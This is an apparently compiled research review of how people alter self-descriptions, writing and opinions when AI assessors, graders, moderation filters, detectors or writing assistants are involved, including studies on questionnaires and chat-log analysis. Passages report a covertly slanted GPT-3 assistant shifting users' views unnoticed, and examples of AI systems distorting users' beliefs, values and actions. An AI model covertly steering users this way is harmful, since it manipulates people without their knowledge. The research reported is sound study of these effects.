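In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Some were told that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the others that a person would. None were told what the task was. They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", and five intuitive ones, such as "I would go by what felt good to me". The average analytical score was 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one. The average intuitive score was 4.20 with an AI assessor and 4.82 with a human one.

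People have nothing at stake in an imaginary application, so another study gave 1,789 people a ranking task that decided whether they could join a real pool of research participants. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. The sum is 10 for someone who ranks all four at the top, 18 for an even mixture, and 26 for someone who ranks all four at the bottom. The median was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a small difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

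The researchers also advertised two event-planning jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, that were identical except that one had an AI assessor and the other a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average rating was 4.41 among applicants for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 among applicants for the other. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment and the two advertisements may have attracted different people.

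In a representative US sample of 1,166 people, the effect was stronger among younger participants and didn't reliably depend on knowledge of AI. The link with age may be due to chance, since the researchers tested more than a dozen participant characteristics and only age passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Comparison with unassessed answers

If people answer differently for an AI assessor than for a human one, the difference alone doesn't show which assessor changed their answers. Goergen and colleagues therefore ran a study in two stages, at least four days apart, which 1,138 people completed. In the first stage, some people expected an AI assessor, some a human and some no assessment. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to an AI or a human assessor.

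| First stage | Average analytical score | Difference from no assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 5.42 | – |
| Human assessor | 5.60 | 0.18 |
| AI assessor | 5.85 | 0.43 |

People thus present themselves as slightly more analytical to any assessor (0.18 points), and as another 0.25 points more analytical when the assessor is an AI. Comparing only the AI and human assessors would have shown just the 0.25-point difference. Without the human assessor, the study would have attributed the full 0.43 points to AI, although about two-fifths of that is ordinary self-presentation.

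Some people described themselves first without an assessor and later for an AI, and their average score rose from 5.39 to 5.87. This comparison alone would be open to doubt because the unassessed description always came first, but the rise is close to the difference between separate groups.

Goergen and colleagues call the unassessed answers an approximation of the "ground truth". They are a good baseline for measuring how much people's answers changed under assessment, but they don't show how analytical anyone really is, because people can flatter themselves in an anonymous questionnaire too.

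### Is the belief about AI the cause?

Goergen and colleagues think people present themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor because they believe AI values analytical traits. In the college study, participants rated how strongly their assessor would emphasise analytical attributes over intuitive ones. The ratings were 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Having an AI assessor raised the belief by 1.61 points, and each point of belief was associated with an analytical score 0.18 points higher. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 points, roughly 70% of the total difference of 0.41 in analytical scores.

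This calculation can't prove that the belief caused the change, because the researchers randomised the assessor but not the belief. Analytical people may simply expect others to value analysis.

They therefore ran two experiments to try to change the belief itself. In one, with 2,321 people, a third group also expected an algorithm but had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong before they ranked their attributes. Their median sum was 20, the same as for the human group, compared with 18 for the ordinary algorithm group. In the other, with 2,370 people, the third group read that it was a "misjudgment" to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and had to explain why. Their median was 21, compared with 19 for the ordinary algorithm group and 20 for the human group, so they presented themselves as more intuitive than people who expected a human.

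This is fairly strong evidence that people were responding to a preference they imagined, because they changed their self-descriptions when the researchers changed what they imagined. But the instruction in the second experiment was close to a hint about the scoring, so some participants may have treated it as a rule.

Two details make the first experiment harder to interpret. In a pretest, the writing exercise removed only about half of the difference in belief between the AI and human groups, yet in the main study it eliminated the difference in behaviour. Writing a critical paragraph may have affected people in some other way, which could have been tested by including a group that wrote about an unrelated subject. About a fifth of the people given the exercise also dropped out, far more than in the other groups.

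Employers often say that AI will do the first screening but a human will make the final decision. In a further study of 2,330 people, the median was 19 under this arrangement, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

### Who gets selected?

Goergen and colleagues applied the results of the two-stage study to a hypothetical employer who accepts only candidates with an average analytical score above 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but fail if a human did. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

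The 27% figure is not the share of hiring decisions that AI assessment would change, because many employers have a fixed number of jobs and take the best candidates. If every applicant's score rose by half a point, more would pass a fixed cut-off, but an employer hiring the top ten would choose the same ten people. That employer's selection would change only if some applicants adjusted more than others.

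People also answer the same questions a little differently on different days. Among people who faced both assessors, answers shifted towards the analytical end by an average of 0.48 points, and the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 for individual shifts. If the shifts were roughly normally distributed, about a third of participants moved the other way or not at all. Some would therefore have passed only with a human assessor. If that share were 10%, the net increase in people passing would be 17 percentage points rather than 27.

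*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), the same researchers' article for managers, recommends telling candidates what the AI evaluates and checking regularly whether candidates are becoming more alike. Disclosure should correct mistaken guesses, but it also gives candidates an actual criterion to game. For example, an employer who announces that the AI rewards empathy may just get more applicants who claim to be empathetic.

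### Working for an AI grader

People can easily change how they describe themselves, but may find it harder to change their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to caption 20 photographs each. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a person would. Both groups knew that the criteria were "interesting", "effortful" and "accurate", and that each caption in the top 30% for its photograph would earn $1. In fact, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption.

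| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The captions clearly changed, but it is less clear that people tried less hard. The difference in time spent disappeared when Almog and colleagues looked separately at captions with and without pasted text, so people who typed their own captions worked about as long for either judge.

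The students graded the captions written for ChatGPT 0.10 points higher, while ChatGPT graded them 0.27 points lower. Almog and colleagues reconcile these results by adjusting for length. An additional 100 characters raised the students' grades by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5, so the 22 additional characters in these captions should have raised those grades by about 0.22 and 0.11 points. Both sets of grades were therefore lower than the captions' length would predict.

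Adjusting for length is debatable because the choice of judge also affected length. An employer gets the whole caption, with its extra detail, and the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. It seems fair to say that these captions had lower quality per character, but not that they were worse overall.

The pasting result may also depend on a few people. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and about ten more such people in the ChatGPT group would be enough to produce the whole gap.

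Both groups knew the same criteria, so the differences are hard to explain as attempts to game a known rule. Participants may have imagined that ChatGPT would reward length, or that a person would prefer something concise. Some may just have cared less about impressing a machine. People rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money, at an average of 4.09 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 4.41 for a person. Others may have pasted less for a human judge because they expected disapproval. The experiment had no group that wrote without a judge, so it can't show whether the AI or the human changed people's behaviour more.

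### Spelling around a filter

On social media, the judge is often a moderation system that may remove a post or show it to fewer people. Users respond with "algospeak", altered or invented words that they hope the system won't recognise. Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about the practice, which includes writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". The creators mostly tried to predict how the algorithm would read their videos. They wanted to avoid unjustified restrictions while still letting their audience find the videos.

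People who change their language to avoid being suppressed by a platform often don't know its moderation rules. University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), an interview about research on TikTok, notes that there are no public statistics on the platform's moderation practices. People of all backgrounds altered their language, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression mainly belonged to marginalised groups. They may have replaced some words that TikTok does filter and others that it never restricted.

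Coded spelling is easier to count than silence. A simple measure is

alteration rate = altered spellings ÷ (altered + ordinary spellings)

If a creator writes a sensitive word normally 70 times and in code 30 times, the rate of coded use is 30%. That rate needs a baseline, such as the rate in the same creator's captions before the filter existed or on a platform without one.

Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* examined captions from over 200,000 film-summary videos on 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels. Most of the creators are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Creators who reuse captions may carry spellings meant for Douyin over to YouTube, so comparing the two platforms could underestimate how much Douyin's moderation changes their language. Coded words can also become a habit or an in-joke. Publishing the list of restricted words would help to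 distinguish these uses from evasion, because people who were only trying to evade the filter should return to ordinary spelling for every word not on the list.

### Writing for AI-text detectors

Students and academics have a similar reason to alter their prose, because software that claims to detect AI-written text often flags human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, each a manuscript by a non-native English writer and its professionally edited version. The detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the human-written texts. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites earlier research in which detectors flagged over 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers but less than 10% of essays by native speakers.

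These error rates give writers a motive to change their style, but they don't show that anyone does. They also suggest that a worried student would struggle to know which changes would help. Park and colleagues found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. A student who simplifies every sentence to seem more human is therefore acting on a guess about the detector, and may make a false accusation more likely.

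Evading AI detectors works much better. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a "humaniser", a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, reduced the detection rate for AI-assisted text to below 4%. The kind of editing that many courses permit could still trigger a flag. The researchers ran the humaniser themselves, so this result doesn't show how many students use one.

Researchers could measure the effect of fear directly by asking students to write two short essays in random order, one they are told a detector will check and one they are told only a teacher will read. They could then compare the vocabulary, sentence length and deletions in each student's two essays. Students who used an AI assistant for either essay would need a separate analysis, because its suggestions could also have changed their style.

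### Drifting towards the AI's suggestions

An AI writing assistant can change what people say even when nobody is judging them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

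Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion, and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant's suggestions. People who wrote quickly moved further towards the assistant's view, but those who took four to six minutes also moved towards it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

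Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with their own view, and 30% did when it disagreed. This makes deliberate conformity an unlikely explanation. But Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, in case people then stuck to them, so they can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice. The same suggestions had less influence as static text than as autocomplete, so part of the effect seems to come from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. But according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, attitudes shifted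 even among people who used none of the suggested text, so counting accepted words would not detect this change.

Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, didn't help. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced the influence of a biased AI in a medical classification task. Participants classified 60 tissue samples with the AI's help and then 25 without it, to test whether the bias remained. The results may differ because people can recheck a classification by looking at the colours in the sample, but they can't check an opinion on the death penalty that way.

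A change in someone's judgement is easier to see if they are first tested without the AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first spent 150 trials judging alone whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. In the next 300 trials, they answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. The researchers could compare each person's later bias with their bias in the first 150 trials.

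Opinions are harder to compare in this way, but *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had each of 1,501 people write a paragraph on a political question, then edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. Any consistent difference between the ratings reflects a change that the writers either missed or didn't mind.

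People sometimes notice how AI changes their writing. In a trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were no less satisfied with them. They seem to have accepted the change knowingly. In contrast, the 19 writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt strongly in control while accepting suggestions that introduced new topics and framings.

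### Measuring how similar texts are

If many people drift towards the same assistant, their writing should become more alike. Researchers usually test this by converting each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |a| is the length of list a drawn as an arrow. Two texts represented by (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Averaging the scores of all pairs of texts gives a single figure for a group.

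*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) measured the similarity of writing by 118 people from India and the US. Participants wrote about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking for leave, either alone or with autocomplete from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

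Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show who moved towards whom. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays by Indians using AI with essays by Americans writing alone, and essays by Americans using AI with essays by Indians writing alone. AI brought the Indian writers closer to the Americans' unaided style (a standardised effect of 0.22) than it brought the Americans to the Indians' (0.12). A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. On the emails alone, which seldom mention anything specific to a country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

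Participants' style changed partly because they accepted the AI's suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues measured AI reliance as the share of characters in the final essay that came from suggestions, which averaged 53% for Indians and 42% for Americans. Participants had to press a key to accept each suggestion, so they knew they were using the AI's words, but they may not have known that their style was changing.

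The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 is less certain than the reported significance test implies. The test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but they come from only 118 people, so one unusual writer affects dozens of pairs.

Text length can also distort the measure. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had suggested that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after late 2022. They cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. As the excerpts got longer, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, eight times the change the original study had reported, although the comments and authors were the same.

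They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real change in what people were saying, but 81% of the original difference between conservatives and liberals remained. With length properly controlled, the difference was no longer detectable. Conservative users' comments had been getting shorter until about 2022, then stopped getting shorter, and the measure had recorded this as a change in how similar the comments were.

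This problem is less serious for randomised experiments that use embeddings designed to compare meaning. Doshi and Hauser found that writers given an AI story idea produce more similar stories, and Liu and Shu found that this well-known result held with all three types of embedding they tried. The essays in Agarwal and colleagues' study were also of similar length in every group. The risk is greater in studies that follow a website over time. Liu and Shu reviewed 12 studies of change over time, and none verifiably adjusted the similarity for length.

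Even a length-adjusted measure can give high similarity scores to texts that share a topic but not a style. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments became more similar in the weeks of major political events, mainly because people were discussing the same news. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) extracts the key points of each essay and measures their similarity separately for each writing prompt. This reduces the influence of wording and length, but the result depends on how well the key points represent the essay.

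## How far can questionnaires be trusted?

A log can show that someone deleted a question or pasted an answer, but researchers have to ask what the person was thinking. Questionnaires are cheap and can cover behaviour that leaves no record, such as deciding not to type a question. But people may not know how they behave or may not want to say, and their attitudes may be only weakly related to their behaviour.

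### The standard scales

A scale is a set of statements that people rate, usually by how strongly they agree, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust in Automation scale in 2000. Singh and colleagues devised the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993 to identify people who might monitor machines too little, and Merritt and colleagues revised it in 2019. Morales-García and colleagues wrote a short scale of dependence on AI for university students in 2024. Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan published the Willingness to Self-Censor scale in 2005.

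| Scale | What it tries to measure | A typical statement, paraphrased | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation | Trust in a particular system | I am wary of this system (counts against trust) | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 |
| Complacency potential, original | Attitudes that could lead to lax monitoring | Even with cruise control set below the limit, I worry at speed traps in case it has failed (counts against complacency) | Ratings from 1 to 5, added up |
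| Complacency potential, revised | The same attitudes | When I have a lot to do, it makes sense to hand a task to automation | 10 statements, half on workload and half on monitoring |
| Dependence on AI | How much students feel they need AI | I need feedback from AI to feel confident in my decisions | 5 statements |
| Willingness to Self-Censor | A general tendency to hide opinions from people who may disagree | I find it hard to say what I think if others won't agree | 8 statements, rated 1 to 5 |

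Researchers reverse the scores for some statements before averaging. If someone gives a 2 to each of the five distrust statements on the Trust in Automation scale and a 5 to each of the seven trust statements, the researcher changes each 2 to a 6 (8 − 2). The average is then (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) ÷ 12, or about 5.4 out of 7.

Researchers usually start validating a scale by checking whether people answer its questions consistently. Cronbach's alpha expresses this as a single number, normally between 0 and 1. For standardised answers,

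α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, surveyed 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Four of their questions asked how often people encountered, thought about, discussed or read about online data collection. The alpha was 0.81, which researchers generally consider good and which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. Twelve questions with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.93, although no single question would be any better. A high alpha shows that the questions have something in common, but not that the score predicts what people do.

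These scales may not predict behaviour very well. Jian and colleagues built theirs from people's judgements about which words express trust and distrust, so it reflects how people talk about trust more than how they use machines. The original complacency scale covers devices such as cruise control and cash machines, and attitudes to those may not carry over to a chatbot. The revised version is less dated, but a high score on it isn't necessarily a fault, since handing a task to a reliable system is often sensible when someone is busy.

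The dependence scale partly measures anxiety, so a nervous student who seldom uses AI could score higher than one who uses it all day and checks everything. The Willingness to Self-Censor scale concerns holding back opinions from people who disagree. Someone who speaks up in every argument may still hide a medical question from an employer who reads chat logs. Some of the evidence for this scale also comes from what people say they would do in hypothetical conversations, and that evidence shows only that one set of answers predicts another.

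### Why a trust score can't reveal appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected subjective ratings as well as records of behaviour. But they conclude that measuring trust doesn't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, partly because people can misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

Even a well-informed and honest trust score would not be enough to show how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones. Anna and Ben, the hypothetical reviewers who each accepted 90 of an AI system's 100 outputs, might give the system the same trust score, although Anna rejected only wrong outputs and Ben only right ones.

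A trust score describes someone's view of the whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each output separately. The score might therefore predict how willing a person is to accept advice in general, but there is little reason to expect it to predict how well they spot bad advice. Asking people how much they trust each output would be more useful, because researchers could check whether they trust the wrong ones less.

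### Asking people what they would do

Questions about a specific situation are harder to answer with a vague attitude. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 US internet users in March 2014 how they would respond to four hypothetical scenarios:

- The government passes a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying.
- The government monitors what people do online. (Some questions replaced the government with an internet company.)
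- The respondent personally receives a legal notice about something they posted.
- A friend posts that they have received a legal notice about illegal downloading.

Penney asked about speech in two ways. One question was whether respondents would be more or less likely to "speak or write about certain topics online", with "no impact" as a possible answer. The other was whether they agreed that they would be more careful about what they said.

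| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% |
| Friend's legal notice | – | 76% |
| Cyberbullying law | 39% | 69% |
| Company surveillance | – | 61% |

The choice of question raises the apparent effect of the cyberbullying law by 30 points, from a minority of respondents to a clear majority. Penney's explanation is that chilling effects often make people cautious without silencing them. That may be right, but people also tend to agree with statements in surveys, and "more careful" covers a lot of harmless behaviour, such as rereading a post to make sure it isn't cruel, which a law against cyberbullying is meant to encourage.

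The order of the scenarios is more informative than the percentages. Whichever question Penney used, a personal legal notice deterred more people from speaking than government surveillance did, and surveillance deterred more than the law. If respondents tend to agree or to exaggerate their caution, that should affect every scenario to some extent, so it is less likely to explain the differences between them.

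The answers are still predictions, and there is some reason to think they overstate how much people change their behaviour. In the survey, 78% said that government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for. But after the Snowden leaks, views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by only 19%, and sensitive Google searches by about 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a careful person may still search and many readers live outside the US. Even so, the 78% is not a forecast that searches on sensitive topics will fall by a similar amount.

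The survey also came nine months after the leaks began, when government surveillance was public knowledge. Respondents who had already changed their habits could truthfully answer that learning about it would have no further effect.

### Asking people what they already do

Daoust-Braun and colleagues asked about existing habits. They told participants that the possibility of surveillance deters some people from certain online activities, then asked how often this applied to them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). This wording makes it easier to admit to holding back by presenting it as something other people do too. It also limits the question to surveillance, since people hold back for many other reasons. However, it suggests an explanation to people who may never have thought about why they post so little.

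| | Searching for information | Expressing opinions | Sharing personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often surveillance deters them (1–5) | 2.44 | 3.04 | 3.19 |
| Expect negative consequences (1–5) | 2.55 | 3.76 | 3.81 |
| Feel a need to do it online (1–5) | 4.42 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The last row makes the first harder to interpret. About 81% of participants chose 1 or 2 when asked whether they felt a need to express opinions online. The question about self-inhibition asked how often surveillance deterred them when they wanted to express something, so someone who rarely wants to can still answer "always". An average of 3.04 doesn't mean people withhold half their opinions, and it can't be compared with a count of abandoned drafts.

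Participants had just completed Festic and colleagues' six-week experiment, so they had probably read more about surveillance than usual, which may also have raised their scores. But the researchers had not yet revealed the experiment's purpose, which reduces the risk that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

People who noticed data collection more often, or expected worse consequences, reported holding back more. The associations were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.09 and 0.18. A difference of one standard deviation in either predictor therefore corresponded to a predicted difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation in holding back. Even with privacy concerns, age, gender and education included, the model explained only 17% of the variation for searching and 13% for opinions.

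A survey taken at one time also can't show whether noticing surveillance makes people hold back or whether cautious people pay more attention to news about surveillance. The researchers expected that people who felt a strong need to communicate online, or thought others expected it of them, would be less affected, but they found no sign of this. Such a difference would have been hard to detect for opinions and personal information, because fewer than 8% of participants reported a strong need or expectation.

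The two surveys found opposite age patterns. In Penney's, younger people were more likely to say that the scenarios would deter them. In the Swiss survey, older people reported holding back more. After adjustment, a 40-year difference in age corresponded to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for opinions. The surveys differ in country and date, but also in their questions. An older person who has always posted little could honestly tell Penney that surveillance would change nothing, and tell the Swiss researchers that it often puts them off. Which age group is "more chilled" may therefore depend on whether the term means a change in behaviour or its usual level.

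### Letting people admit something without revealing it

People may censor their answers to surveys about self-censorship. Some skip the question, as many of Karpa's respondents in Kazakhstan did, and others give a safe answer that looks like a sincere one.

A list experiment reduces the need to lie. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show one of them four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have deleted a question to a chatbot because I feared my employer would see it". People report only how many of the statements apply to them, not which ones. If the average is 2.1 in the group with four statements and 2.4 in the group with five, then

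2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3

so an estimated 30% of people have deleted such a question. If only 18% admit it when researchers ask a third group directly, the difference of 12 points suggests that some people are hiding it.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose each group has 500 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval around the 30% would then run from about 18% to 42%, so the comparison with the direct question would be inconclusive. Asking 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points instead of 12, and a list experiment would need roughly 17,000 people to match that.

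The method also assumes that the additional statement doesn't change how people count the others. Someone to whom all five apply loses their protection, because answering "five" reveals that every statement applies to them, so researchers choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person. The method produces only group estimates, so it can't identify which individuals censor themselves.

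### Preferring one adviser and following another

In November 2026, Kappes and colleagues reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants said they preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two earlier experiments, apparently from the same project, that show how such a comparison works. Participants, 138 in the first experiment and 578 in the second, rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one). They then played an investment game for real rewards, with 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round, they chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and made a final choice.

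The average preference in the first experiment was 56.8, slightly in favour of human advisers. On average, participants moved 43% of the way from their initial choice towards the advice, with no reliable difference between AI and human advisers. The second experiment gave the same results. A researcher with only the preference ratings might have wrongly expected people to neglect the AI's advice.

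The gap between attitude and behaviour is smaller than it first appears, though. A rating of 57 is close to indifference, so participants had little aversion for their behaviour in the game to contradict. People with strong preferences did use advice from the source they favoured more. Musso (2024), in a later abstract also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, concludes that preference and use of advice are independent, which seems too strong given that result.

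The preference scale also measured a different choice from the one participants faced in the game. On the scale, they chose between two advisers, whereas in the game they received advice and decided how far to follow it. Someone can prefer a human and still find an AI's suggestion useful. When Musso asked people whether they intended to take the advice, their answers predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. Questionnaires are likely to work better when the questions are about the particular act that researchers want to predict.

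People's stated preferences can also differ from their behaviour. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, in three experiments with financial incentives. People followed ChatGPT's advice more often and were more satisfied with it. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. If so, their stated preference was a guess about advice they had not yet read, and it could change quickly with experience.

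Questionnaires can understate people's aversion to AI as well as exaggerate it, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every result. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people who only had to evaluate advice considered AI's as valid as a human's, but people who had to decide whether to follow it preferred the human's. For example, people rated health plans written by AI just as highly, but were more likely to adopt plans that a human recommended. A questionnaire that asked only about the quality of the advice would have missed this aversion.

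The meta-analysis also found that people were more receptive to AI when the stakes were low or the matter felt distant. This might explain the contrast with the investment experiments, since the stakes are lower in an investment game than in a decision about one's health. In any case, the error in people's answers can go in either direction, so researchers need to check for it in each kind of decision.

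### Motives, perceived risk and screening

Questionnaires are most useful for learning what behaviour doesn't show, such as why someone stayed silent. Penney asked respondents whether they would challenge a legal notice they believed was mistaken, and 34% said they would. Among those who said no or didn't know, 81% gave the cost of a legal challenge as a reason, 66% the time it would take and 53% a wish to avoid trouble. A log would show only that these people took no action. Their reasons suggest that free legal help might do more for them than reassurance, although people may find it easier to admit to a lack of money than to fear.

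Perceived risk is also a belief, so asking people about it makes sense even when they are wrong. The Swiss participants thought searching for information was much less risky than expressing opinions. They may have underestimated the danger of searching, since a search history can reveal a great deal about a person. But an employer or chatbot company that wants to know what worries its users still needs to know what they believe.

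Scales may also help identify people who are susceptible to over-reliance or self-censorship, as long as nobody treats the result as a diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 reviewers are prone to accepting wrong AI outputs, and a complacency scale flags 70% of them but also 30% of the others. It will flag 14 prone reviewers and 24 who aren't, so nearly two-thirds of those flagged will be false alarms. That may be acceptable if flagged reviewers get an hour of extra training, but not if they lose their jobs.

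## What do chat logs reveal at scale?

Chat logs show what people typed to a chatbot when no researcher had set the task or asked the questions. They also contain private information, so some large studies have a language model read the conversations and give researchers only the totals.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool for such studies called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A study takes four steps:

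1. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the user pushes back against the AI at any point.
2. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers every question.
3. The tool adds up the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude writes a name and description for each group, or cluster.
4. The tool drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations. Researchers see only the totals and the descriptions.

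### Errors that nobody can look up

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in a post about outside researchers' use of the tool that mistakes in Claude's answers are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives guidance on the most likely mistakes. For example, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem, however small, in every one unless it has the option of answering that nothing went wrong.

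Cluster descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. For example, a correct answer without caveats may be described as "overconfidence". This is partly by design, because the tool's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore recommends using multiple-choice questions to estimate how common a behaviour is, and using clusters only to illustrate it. In the company's original tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, but those tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about behaviour.

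Researchers can sometimes check Claude's labels against an automatic record, though no such record exists for whether a user doubted an answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to classify about 400,000 sessions with a coding agent, and the software had separately logged whether any code changed. The log showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code.

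Even a good classifier can make a rare behaviour look much more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations show some behaviour, and the classifier detects 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones, so the behaviour will look about eleven times as common as it is.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for rare behaviour of this kind. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

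Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, which distorts a value judgement. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates their position, which distorts an action.

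A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential distortion | Example of mild | Example of severe | Moderate or severe conversations analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI fails to correct a mistaken statistic | The AI confirms a delusion | 7,200 |
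| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for the AI's moral opinion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 7,883 |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 13,172 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, potential for distorted actions is the most common.

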